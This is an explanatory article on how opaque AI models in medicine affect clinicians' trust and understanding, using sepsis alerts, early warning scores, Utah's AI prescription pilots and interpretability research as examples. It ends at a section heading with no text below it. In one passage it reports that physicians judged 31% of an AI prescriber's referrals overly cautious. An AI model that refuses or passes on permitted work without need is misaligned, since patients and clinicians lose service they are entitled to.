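# Black-box AI models in decision support: how opacity affects trust in recommendations and understanding of them

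## What black-box models are and where they advise people

A black-box, or opaque, model is a computer model that turns inputs into outputs in a way its users cannot follow, either because the calculation is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Hospitals, insurers and public agencies use opaque models to advise on diagnoses, treatments, insurance cover and benefits. Most of this is decision support, in which software recommends and a person decides, rather than automated decision-making, in which the software's output is final. Experiments have found that people sometimes distrust advice they cannot check, which is the usual complaint about opaque models, but also that they sometimes accept opaque advice that is wrong.

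### What a doctor can learn about a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that screens patients for sepsis. Version 2 of the model scores each adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes the hospital's threshold, staff get an alert. Epic counted 731 hospitals using this version in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

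Suppose an alert comes up for a 68-year-old man with a score of 37. His doctor can find out a fair amount about the model in general. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists its kinds of input: age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication, procedures and earlier use of care. The paper also identifies the model as a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a collection of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. The software adds the trees' outputs together. Epic's customers can get full details of how the company developed the model.

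The doctor can also learn how often such alerts are right, if somebody has measured it. Wong and colleagues did so across 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. At each health system, they picked the threshold that caught 60% of the patients who went on to meet the criteria for sepsis. Between 13% and 26% of the patients who scored above that threshold had sepsis, depending on the health system.

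The doctor cannot follow the calculation from this man's record to the number 37. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At Mass General Brigham in Boston, where Dutta's team ran the model without showing its scores to clinicians, a threshold of 9 gave the best compromise between missed cases and false alarms. With those thresholds, a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan and Mass General Brigham but not at Emory.

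### Where opacity comes from

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the reader's lack of technical skill, and the scale and complexity of machine learning itself. Each needs a different remedy, and medicine has examples of all three.

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, was opaque because of secrecy. It was a penalised logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of predictive model. "Penalised" means that training pushes the coefficients towards zero, to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. The software multiplies each input x by a fixed coefficient b, adds up the results to get z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and turns z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Anyone with the coefficients and a calculator could rework a patient's score. But the model was proprietary,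 so patients and outside researchers could not simply look up the coefficients.

Lack of skill is a separate obstacle. A nurse may learn nothing from a full list of coefficients, and a doctor may misread a clearly displayed score of 60 as a 60% risk. Training helps, as does a colleague who can explain what the numbers mean.

Sepsis Watch, the subject of *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), is an example of a tool that is opaque because it is complex. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, paid for its entire development, so the opacity need not come from an outside seller's secrecy. Sepsis Watch uses deep learning, which passes the input through layers of simple calculations governed by a very large number of learned values. An engineer can print out every value and still be unable to explain, in terms a doctor would recognise, why one patient scored high.

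Publishing a model's code removes only the opacity caused by secrecy, and with machine learning it may not do even that, because training code does not contain the values that training produces. For version 2 of the sepsis model, Epic fixed the architecture, inputs and settings, and Mass General Brigham then trained the model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters. Epic's code alone would therefore not reveal the model that ran in Boston. Readers would also need the trained trees, and even then the model's scale would make it hard to understand.

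Hospitals that moved from version 1 to version 2 therefore switched from a model that people could have read, given access, to one that is hard to read even with access. The new model also predicted sepsis better. Across the four health systems, Wong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model and 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison cannot establish that the added complexity improved the accuracy, because Epic also let hospitals tune the new model to their own patients and addressed earlier criticisms of the method.

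Whether a model is opaque also depends on the person. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* concludes that the same model can be opaque to two people to different degrees, because they know different things about it. Asking whether a model is a black box therefore requires specifying for whom. For example, version 1 of the sepsis model could be fully clear to its developer but opaque to the patient.

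### Understanding, trust and reliance

Arguments about opaque advice tend to run together four things: understanding a model, understanding one of its recommendations, trusting it and relying on it.

Understanding a model means knowing what it predicts, from which data, and how often it is wrong. Version 2 of the sepsis model, for example, predicts sepsis under a research definition called Sepsis-3. US hospitals use a narrower definition for quality reporting, so a doctor with that definition in mind is getting advice about a somewhat different condition. Among the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 and 2,366 under a computerised version of the reporting definition.

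Understanding a recommendation means knowing which of this patient's measurements raised his score to 37 and what would have lowered it. A doctor can have either kind of understanding without the other. She may know the alert's exact error rate without knowing what triggered it tonight, or see that a fast heartbeat raised the score without knowing that most such alerts are false.

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on advice. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on the work of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who in 1995 defined trust within organisations as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone does, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. For a clinician, this means being willing to adopt a system's recommendations in a risky situation despite having little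 ability to check them. Under this definition, opacity does not rule out trust, since a doctor who could verify every step of the calculation would have little need for it.

Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. The 2025 review lists researchers who treat trust as a belief, as a feeling, or as the act of relying. These differences make results about trust hard to compare.

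Reliance, a separate concept, is what a person does with the advice, and experimenters measure it by whether people follow the advice. A doctor who thinks little of the sepsis alert may still order a blood culture because hospital protocol requires one, while another who thinks well of it may be too busy to respond. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failings. The figure measures the staff's behaviour and doesn't show what they thought of the model.

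Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. People can fail at this by accepting a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias, or by dismissing sound advice. The review by Wong and colleagues has examples of both from before the current wave of AI. Clinicians override many medication warnings because so many are pointless, and some errors get through as a result. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, relied too heavily on its faulty software, and patients suffered severe harm.

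The Michigan figures show why maximum trust would be the wrong goal. Of every 100 patients the model flagged there, about 13 had sepsis. A doctor who trusted every alert would order tests, and perhaps antibiotics, for the 87 who did not need them. Ignoring every alert would be right 87 times out of 100 but wrong for the 13 patients with sepsis. At the threshold used in that study, 40% of the patients who developed sepsis never set off an alert in time, so a doctor who took the absence of an alert as reassurance would also be relying on the model too much. A campaign to raise trust in the alert would push staff towards treating all 100 flagged patients, when they need some way to tell which 13 have sepsis.

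### Copilots that write notes and copilots that recommend care

A medical copilot is an AI assistant that advises clinicians while they work. Most now run on a language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. People use "copilot" for two rather different products.

One kind of clinical AI tool listens to the consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. These tools are already common. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, put their adoption at 79% in January, though that figure is only a rough indication. The other kind recommends care by proposing a diagnosis, a test or a drug, either when the clinician asks or unprompted, as with AI Consult, a copilot that researchers have trialled in Kenyan clinics.

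The two products differ in how easily a clinician can check their output. A doctor who has just seen a patient can compare a draft note with her own memory of the conversation, so the model's opacity hardly matters for that purpose. She cannot check a suggested diagnosis in the same way, because nobody in the room knows the right answer yet. She has to weigh it against her own judgement, which the copilot is meant to supplement. The two products are not entirely distinct, however. A note that leaves out a symptom will mislead whoever reads it next, and a note-writer that fills in the "plan" section has started to recommend care.

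Models also advise people outside the clinic, for instance at insurers deciding which treatments to pay for.

### Utah's staged pilots

A clinician still makes the decision with both kinds of copilot, but Utah is testing what happens when that changes. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with a licensing agency to temporarily relax a state rule for one product from one company. Several of the resulting pilots involve prescriptions.

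The earliest, with the company Doctronic, covers only renewals of drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. In its initial phase, a physician must authorise every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. The sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own doctors. About three months in, the state wrote in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet and knew of no serious safety incidents. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the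 agreement only after the fact, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state continued the pilot and set up a joint working group with the board. It has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

In October 2026 Utah went a step further and let an AI write first prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Nolla Health's software may prescribe for acne, at prices from $4.99 a month, with physician review in three stages. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone. The software can choose only from a short list of creams and gels. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* list the cases it must block or pass to a human, including minors, pregnant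 patients and severe acne. These public limits do not explain how the software grades a particular face.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which follows the company's account, describes three stages of decreasing physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve every prescription before it goes out. For up to 500 more patients, the software prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

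The software begins as decision support and becomes automated decision-making, a shift that requires neither a change in the model nor a better understanding of it. The state is relying on a track record, and how informative that record is depends on how the physicians review cases. If they see the AI's proposal before forming their own view, automation bias will raise the agreement rate, and a high rate will partly reflect their deference. The rate also depends on how agreement is counted. Doctronic's results include a more flattering figure of 97%, which is the share of cases where at least one of two reviewing physicians found renewal appropriate.

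Small samples are a further limit. If none of n patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That is 3% for 100 patients and 0.6% for 500. Those odds are tolerable for acne cream, where serious harm is unlikely to begin with, but would be poor for a heart drug.

It is not settled whether the software is a medical device that needs federal review. The law professor Sara Gerke raises the question in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), because a state can waive only its own rules. Responsibility is clearer, since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says every prescription is issued under the licence of a human physician, who counts as the prescriber. By the last stage, that physician will be responsible for the prescriptions even though as many as nine in ten may not have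 been reviewed by any doctor.

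## How a trained model reaches a recommendation without readable reasons

Hospitals use many kinds of model to predict which patients on a general ward are about to deteriorate. Researchers usually define deterioration as death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of the prediction. A nurse can calculate some of these predictions on paper, while others come from neural networks. Every model produces a number, which triggers a recommendation to act if it crosses a threshold.

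### A score that a nurse can add up

NEWS2 is the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which hospitals across the English NHS use. A nurse records seven observations and looks up the points for each on a chart, the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). A 68-year-old man with a fever might score as follows:

| Observation | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 2 |
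| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 a minute | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

Under the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a total of 5 or 6 means that a clinician trained in acute illness should respond urgently. At 7 or more, the team must also include staff with critical care skills, so this man gets the stronger response.

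His doctor can follow the whole calculation and see that his breathing and pulse account for four of the seven points, and that he would score 6 if his pulse fell to 110. She can also notice if the wrong oxygen scale was used. The chart has a separate scale for patients whose lung disease makes carbon dioxide build up in the blood, and on that scale 94% without extra oxygen scores 0. If he is one of those patients, his total should have been 6.

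According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, NEWS2 was developed from expert opinion and omits age, frailty and laboratory results. Gim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, add that the score weights each sign separately and ignores trends. A pulse of 112 scores 2 points whether it is rising or falling. The chart also doesn't explain why the second point starts at 111 rather than 105, so the doctor can follow every step but has to trust the experts' numbers.

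### Several hundred decision trees

eCARTv5 is a proprietary model for the same task. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, gave it 97 inputs, including age, vital signs, laboratory values, nurses' assessments, the time of day and recent trends. Like version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, it is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble.

Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient. The first question in one tree might be whether his highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours was above 24 breaths a minute. If it was, the next question might be about his blood pressure, and if not, about his age. Every route through the tree ends in a small positive or negative number. The software adds up the numbers from all the trees, converts the total into a probability and rescales it to a score from 0 to 100.

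Such ensembles often have hundreds of trees, and *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* used an earlier version of eCART that had thousands. With 500 trees and four questions on each route, this man's score would be the sum of 500 numbers that depend on 2,000 comparisons.

A doctor could check any one of those comparisons without learning why the patient scored high. His pulse might appear in 200 of the trees, with various cut-offs and after different earlier comparisons. A pulse of 112 doesn't add a fixed number of points, because its effect depends on his other values. The developers can rank the inputs by how much they matter to the model as a whole, and breathing rate, oxygen supply, blood pressure and heart rate ranked highest. But that ranking is the same for every patient. Churpek and colleagues call these models "complex and difficult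 to interpret", and say clinicians need a further method to show what is driving one patient's risk.

Like Epic's sepsis score, the model's score is not a percentage risk. Deterioration is rare, and tree models can perform poorly on rare outcomes, so the team trained the model on a sample in which deterioration followed half of the observations. The thresholds for moderate and high risk are 93 and 97. In past records from 21 hospitals, deterioration followed within 24 hours for 9% of scores at or above 93 and 14% of those at or above 97.

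### What a threshold decides

Setting a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept in order to catch more patients. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores on the records of 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health System. Patients deteriorated in 16,693 of those stays. The results for three of the scores, including the original version of NEWS, were:

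| Score and threshold | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations with a prior alert |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 5 | 31.8% | 84.2% |
| NEWS, 7 | 14.2% | 67.3% |
| eCARTv5, 94 | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| eCARTv5, 97 | 12.9% | 76.1% |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 41 | 33.5% | 82.0% |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 54 | 10.5% | 53.7% |

Raising the NEWS threshold from 5 to 7 would have removed alerts from 63,810 stays and missed 2,817 more deteriorations. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how many staff are free to respond and how much harm a late response does, so it cannot be chosen from the model's output alone. A patient just below the threshold may also be almost as ill as one just above it.

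The tree ensemble was the most accurate of the six, with an AUROC of 0.895 against 0.829 for NEWS. AgileMD, the company behind eCART, is an author affiliation in both this comparison and the validation study, so a test by an unconnected team would carry more weight. At Yale, the proprietary Epic Deterioration Index scored 0.808, lower than NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that Epic had not publicly shared the details of the model's structure or training.

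### A neural network

In *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025) built neural networks to predict deterioration in ward patients. The basic version takes 55 values from the patient's record and the time since admission. If a value is missing, the software generally uses the last known one, or the median across patients if there is none.

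The network consists of layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Its output becomes an input to the next layer. Some layers are recurrent, meaning they carry a list of numbers forward from one set of observations to the next. The man's current score can therefore depend on how his pulse has changed since yesterday. The last layer produces a single total and turns it into a risk with the same formula as a logistic regression.

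Kotula and colleagues tried thresholds based on workload. When they flagged the 5% of observations with the highest risk, their best version caught 52% of the observations that preceded a deterioration, and 12.5% of its flags were correct. Flagging 15% raised the share caught to about 71%, but fewer than 6% of the flags were correct. This version also used medical terms from clinical notes, which barely improved its accuracy.

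A doctor who inspected the network would find lists of weights and, for each patient, lists of intermediate values, none with a label such as "poor circulation". Even small networks have many weights. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) used a small network to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its eight inputs feed a layer of 180 units, which feeds a second layer of 180, which feeds the output. Counting one constant per unit, the network has 34,381 adjustable numbers, compared with nine for a logistic regression on the same inputs.

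### How training finds the numbers

People chose the points on the NEWS2 chart. For a tree ensemble or a neural network, people choose the general design and a computer finds the adjustable numbers, or parameters, from past cases. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give a formula that covers many training methods. The computer looks for the model f that minimises

(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + complexity(f)

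Here n is the number of past cases, xᵢ is the data for case i, and yᵢ is the outcome of that case. The loss is larger the further the prediction was from the outcome. The complexity term penalizes elaborate models. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model used a penalty of this kind.

A common loss for yes-or-no outcomes is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what happened. If a patient deteriorated after the model put his risk at 20%, the loss for him is 1.61. At 25%, it would have been 1.39. With a neural network, the software calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the average loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. With boosted trees, the software lowers the loss by adding one tree at a time.

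The prediction loss depends only on the final prediction, so a network that predicts well scores the same whether its middle layers track blood volume and infection or some mixture of quantities that no doctor has a name for. The complexity term does not change this, since it typically favours smaller weights or fewer branches, which need not make medical sense. A unit's position within its layer also has no meaning, because the 180 units in a layer could swap places, along with their connections, without changing any prediction.

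Developers who want an input to affect a model's output in a sensible way have to build that in. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used points-based models to predict whether prisoners in Catalonia will return to prison, and restricted the points so that progress in rehabilitation could only lower the predicted risk. A similar rule in a medical neural network would control how an input may affect the output, but the steps in between would still have no medical names.

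### When the output is text

With a copilot built on a language model, the doctor can describe the case in ordinary words and get text back. The software splits her description into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a neural network with billions of parameters. The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again to get the next. If a network had 70 billion parameters and used each once per token, a recommendation of 200 tokens would take about 14 trillion multiplications.

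Developers first train a language model with the same kind of loss, but the model predicts the next token in a text instead of a patient's outcome. They then train it further, for example on people's ratings of its answers. Most of the training text does not record what happened to real patients, so the model's advice partly reflects what people tend to write about an illness.

A hospital also can no longer inspect or adjust the threshold. If the copilot advises sending the man to intensive care, that advice reflects some balance between missed cases and false alarms, but nobody set that balance as a number. The doctor can ask for a percentage risk, but the model generates that figure as text, like the rest of its answer, so someone would have to compare such figures with real outcomes before she could rely on them. Because the software often picks tokens partly at random, the same question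 can also get different answers.

Unlike the other models, the language model gives her sentences that look like reasons. It generates them through the same token-by-token process as the advice, and separate evidence is needed to establish whether they describe how it arrived at that advice.

### Equally accurate models, opposite answers

Many settings of a model's parameters usually fit the past cases about equally well, and the random numbers that training starts from can affect which one it reaches. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) uses the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models that perform almost equally well make conflicting predictions. In one set of American data on reoffending, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one made a different prediction for over 17% of people.

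Two models can disagree in this way even when their overall accuracy is the same. Suppose each predicts whether 1,000 patients will deteriorate and is wrong about 100 of them, so both are 90% accurate. Because the outcome is yes or no, they disagree on the patients that only one of them gets wrong. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 200 patients. If both are wrong about the same k patients, each is wrong alone on 100 − k, so they disagree on 200 − 2k.

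The maximum is therefore 200. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, cite a result that separately trained networks are expected to disagree about as often as they err, if their probabilities are well calibrated as a group. In the example, that would mean about 100 opposite answers and 50 shared errors.

Lockfisch and colleagues also measured disagreement on medical images. For each combination of image type and network design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. Almost all were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. The share of images on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. The diagnosis for some patients therefore depended on the random starting values.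 However, the test was strict, since one different answer among the 50 counted as disagreement, and the ultrasound networks had only 546 training images.

Larger models can be as consistent as smaller ones, or more so. When Lockfisch and colleagues switched to a bigger network, disagreement fell wherever accuracy clearly improved and otherwise hardly changed. Miller and Blume compared neural networks with logistic regressions of about equal accuracy and found the networks less stable. They trained models on 500 simulated cases, changing only the random start. For people with a true risk of 40% to 50%, the predictions varied over a range of about 11 percentage points for a small network and 14 for a larger one. Logistic regression with a standard solver gave the same answer every time. In the heart attack data, the networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients, but these patients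 were usually so far above the 7% threshold that the recommendation stayed the same.

Readable models can also disagree with each other. Singh and Castillo's models were simple points scores, and many different sets of points were about equally accurate. But these models agreed about individual prisoners far more often than in the theoretical worst case, so having many good models does not always mean much disagreement.

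Suppose the man on the ward asks why he set off an alarm. With NEWS2, his doctor can point to his breathing, his pulse and the other signs that earned points. With the tree ensemble, the neural network or the sepsis alert, she can tell him how often such alarms are right but not how the model reached his score. If two equally accurate models disagree about him, a full answer would include that another training run might not have flagged him, for reasons unrelated to his health. One of the two models must be right about him, but their equal accuracy doesn't show which.

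A hospital could use such disagreements as a warning. Lockfisch and colleagues grouped up to ten networks, accepted a prediction only when all of them agreed, and left the rest to human experts. This generally made the accepted predictions more accurate and more stable, but on chest X-rays some errors got through because every network made them. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. That rule would be unsafe on a hospital ward, because staff would miss more patients who are deteriorating.

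### Reading the inside of a large model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network is computing from its internal values. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that newer ones have far surpassed. Single units in such a model rarely have a clear meaning, so the researchers trained a substitute network made of "features", many of which people can label by looking at the text that activates them. They then traced which features led to a given output.

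In one prompt, the researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model answered visual disturbances. The prompt did not name pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for that condition were active between the symptoms and the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead gave a symptom that fitted a different diagnosis. Training can thus produce an intermediate step that a doctor would recognise, even though the loss does not require one.

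The method is far from ready to explain advice at the bedside. It gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered a small fraction of the model's workings. The substitute network is an approximation, so they had to check their findings by intervening in the original model. Each trace explains one token, so a 200-token recommendation would need 200 traces, each of which can take a person hours to understand. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which a hospital does not have when it uses a commercial copilot over the internet.

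Better tools would not remove every difficulty. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes that a faithful account of a model's internal logic may itself be complex, and distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. The pre-eclampsia features are evidence that the model linked the woman's symptoms to that diagnosis. Her doctor still needs to examine her and run tests to find out whether she has it.

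## Errors that an unreadable model can hide

Developers usually test a prediction model on past cases withheld from its training. Those cases come from the same records as the training cases and share their quirks, so a model can pass the test and still give bad advice. Sometimes the model has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the real question. In other cases, the developers trained it to predict a proxy target, an outcome that is easy to record but a poor substitute for the one that matters.

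### Asthma and pneumonia

An early case dates from the mid-1990s, when a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a less accurate model made of rules that people could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

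The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern linking it to survival was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Asthma therefore predicted survival because of the treatment, but the model was supposed to help decide who got that treatment. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home the patients who most needed to stay.

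Ordinary testing could not expose the error because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. A prediction of low risk was correct for them, so deleting the rule would probably have lowered the model's score. In slides for the talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes such a model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

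The researchers had not found the asthma rule inside the neural network, but they inferred that it was there because simpler models had learned it from the same data. They could have corrected the network for asthma, for instance by retraining it without those patients, but they rejected it because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get more aggressive care, and the network might then rate pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had the asthma error too, but they could fix it by changing one coefficient.

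Caruana and colleagues later returned to the data with a more flexible model that people can still read. For each input x, the software learns a curve f(x), and for a few pairs of inputs it learns a surface, which it can display as a heat map. If p is the probability of death, the model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Because the software only adds these terms together, a reader can examine them one at a time. The model was also slightly more accurate than the alternatives tested, with an AUROC of 0.858 on 4,352 test patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the best unreadable model.

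The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. Suppose it subtracts 0.3 from the left-hand side of the formula. A patient whose risk would otherwise be 10% then gets a prediction of 7.6%. An expert can change this term without changing any other. Setting it to zero restores the 10%, and setting it to +0.3 gives 13%.

In the new model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients, too, get earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern, although they had readable models. To catch such a pattern, someone with medical knowledge has to look at the right term, which becomes harder as models grow. When Caruana and colleagues built the same kind of model to predict hospital readmission, it had more than 4,000 terms, too many for experts to examine carefully.

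### Cost as a proxy for illness

American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give chronically ill people access to specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits (Scientific American, *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*). *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used commercial product. Patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and for those between the 55th and 96th percentiles, their doctors helped decide (Chicago Booth, *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*).

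The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is a reasonable proxy for illness in that sick people tend to cost more, but unequal access to care meant that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one received $12,000 of care last year while the other, who struggled to get appointments, received $9,000. A perfect predictor of cost would rank the second person lower, and that ranking would be correct when tested against actual costs.

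Obermeyer and colleagues found the error by comparing the scores with a different outcome, the patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Few outsiders could have done this. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the researchers had the algorithm's predictions, the data and objective behind it, and records of what happened to the patients.

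To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, according to NIHCM, a health research foundation. In the simulation, the percentage of Black patients among those getting extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. HealthExec reported that retraining the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. All these figures describe the product as it was before the researchers began working to correct it.

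Reading the algorithm's full calculation might not have revealed the problem, because each input could have had a sensible effect on predicted cost. The mistake was the choice of what to predict, which a doctor could have questioned after reading a one-line description of the target.

### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model had a poor target and inputs that acted as shortcuts. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model set off alerts in 18% of stays. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis developed (67%), so its sensitivity, the share of cases it caught, was 33%. Only 183 stays had an alert for a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one in every 38 stays with an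 alert.

The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to what the model was trained to predict. Epic had used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, because the company had tested the model against its own definition.

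The inputs made this worse, because they included antibiotics. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders treatment, the order enters the record and can raise the score. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage, and measured it on 77,582 stays at Michigan by progressively removing the later predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged stays with sepsis |
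|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the formal criteria. The usual evaluation counts every prediction made until the criteria are met, so it included many made after a clinician already suspected sepsis. Without those predictions, the model did slightly worse than chance. Part of the drop may be because early predictions have less data to draw on.

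Both teams compared the scores with times in the patients' records, which they could do without seeing the coefficients. Version 1 was a logistic regression, so publishing its coefficients would have shown whether antibiotics raised the score, but not how much of the model's accuracy depended on antibiotics.

An alert that largely repeats a doctor's suspicion may still be useful if it gets somebody to act. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients flagged by Epic's model either to have the warning shown to their clinicians or to receive usual care. Patients in the warning group got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial covered only one health system, but it measured patient outcomes, which an AUROC does not.

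### What version 2 fixed

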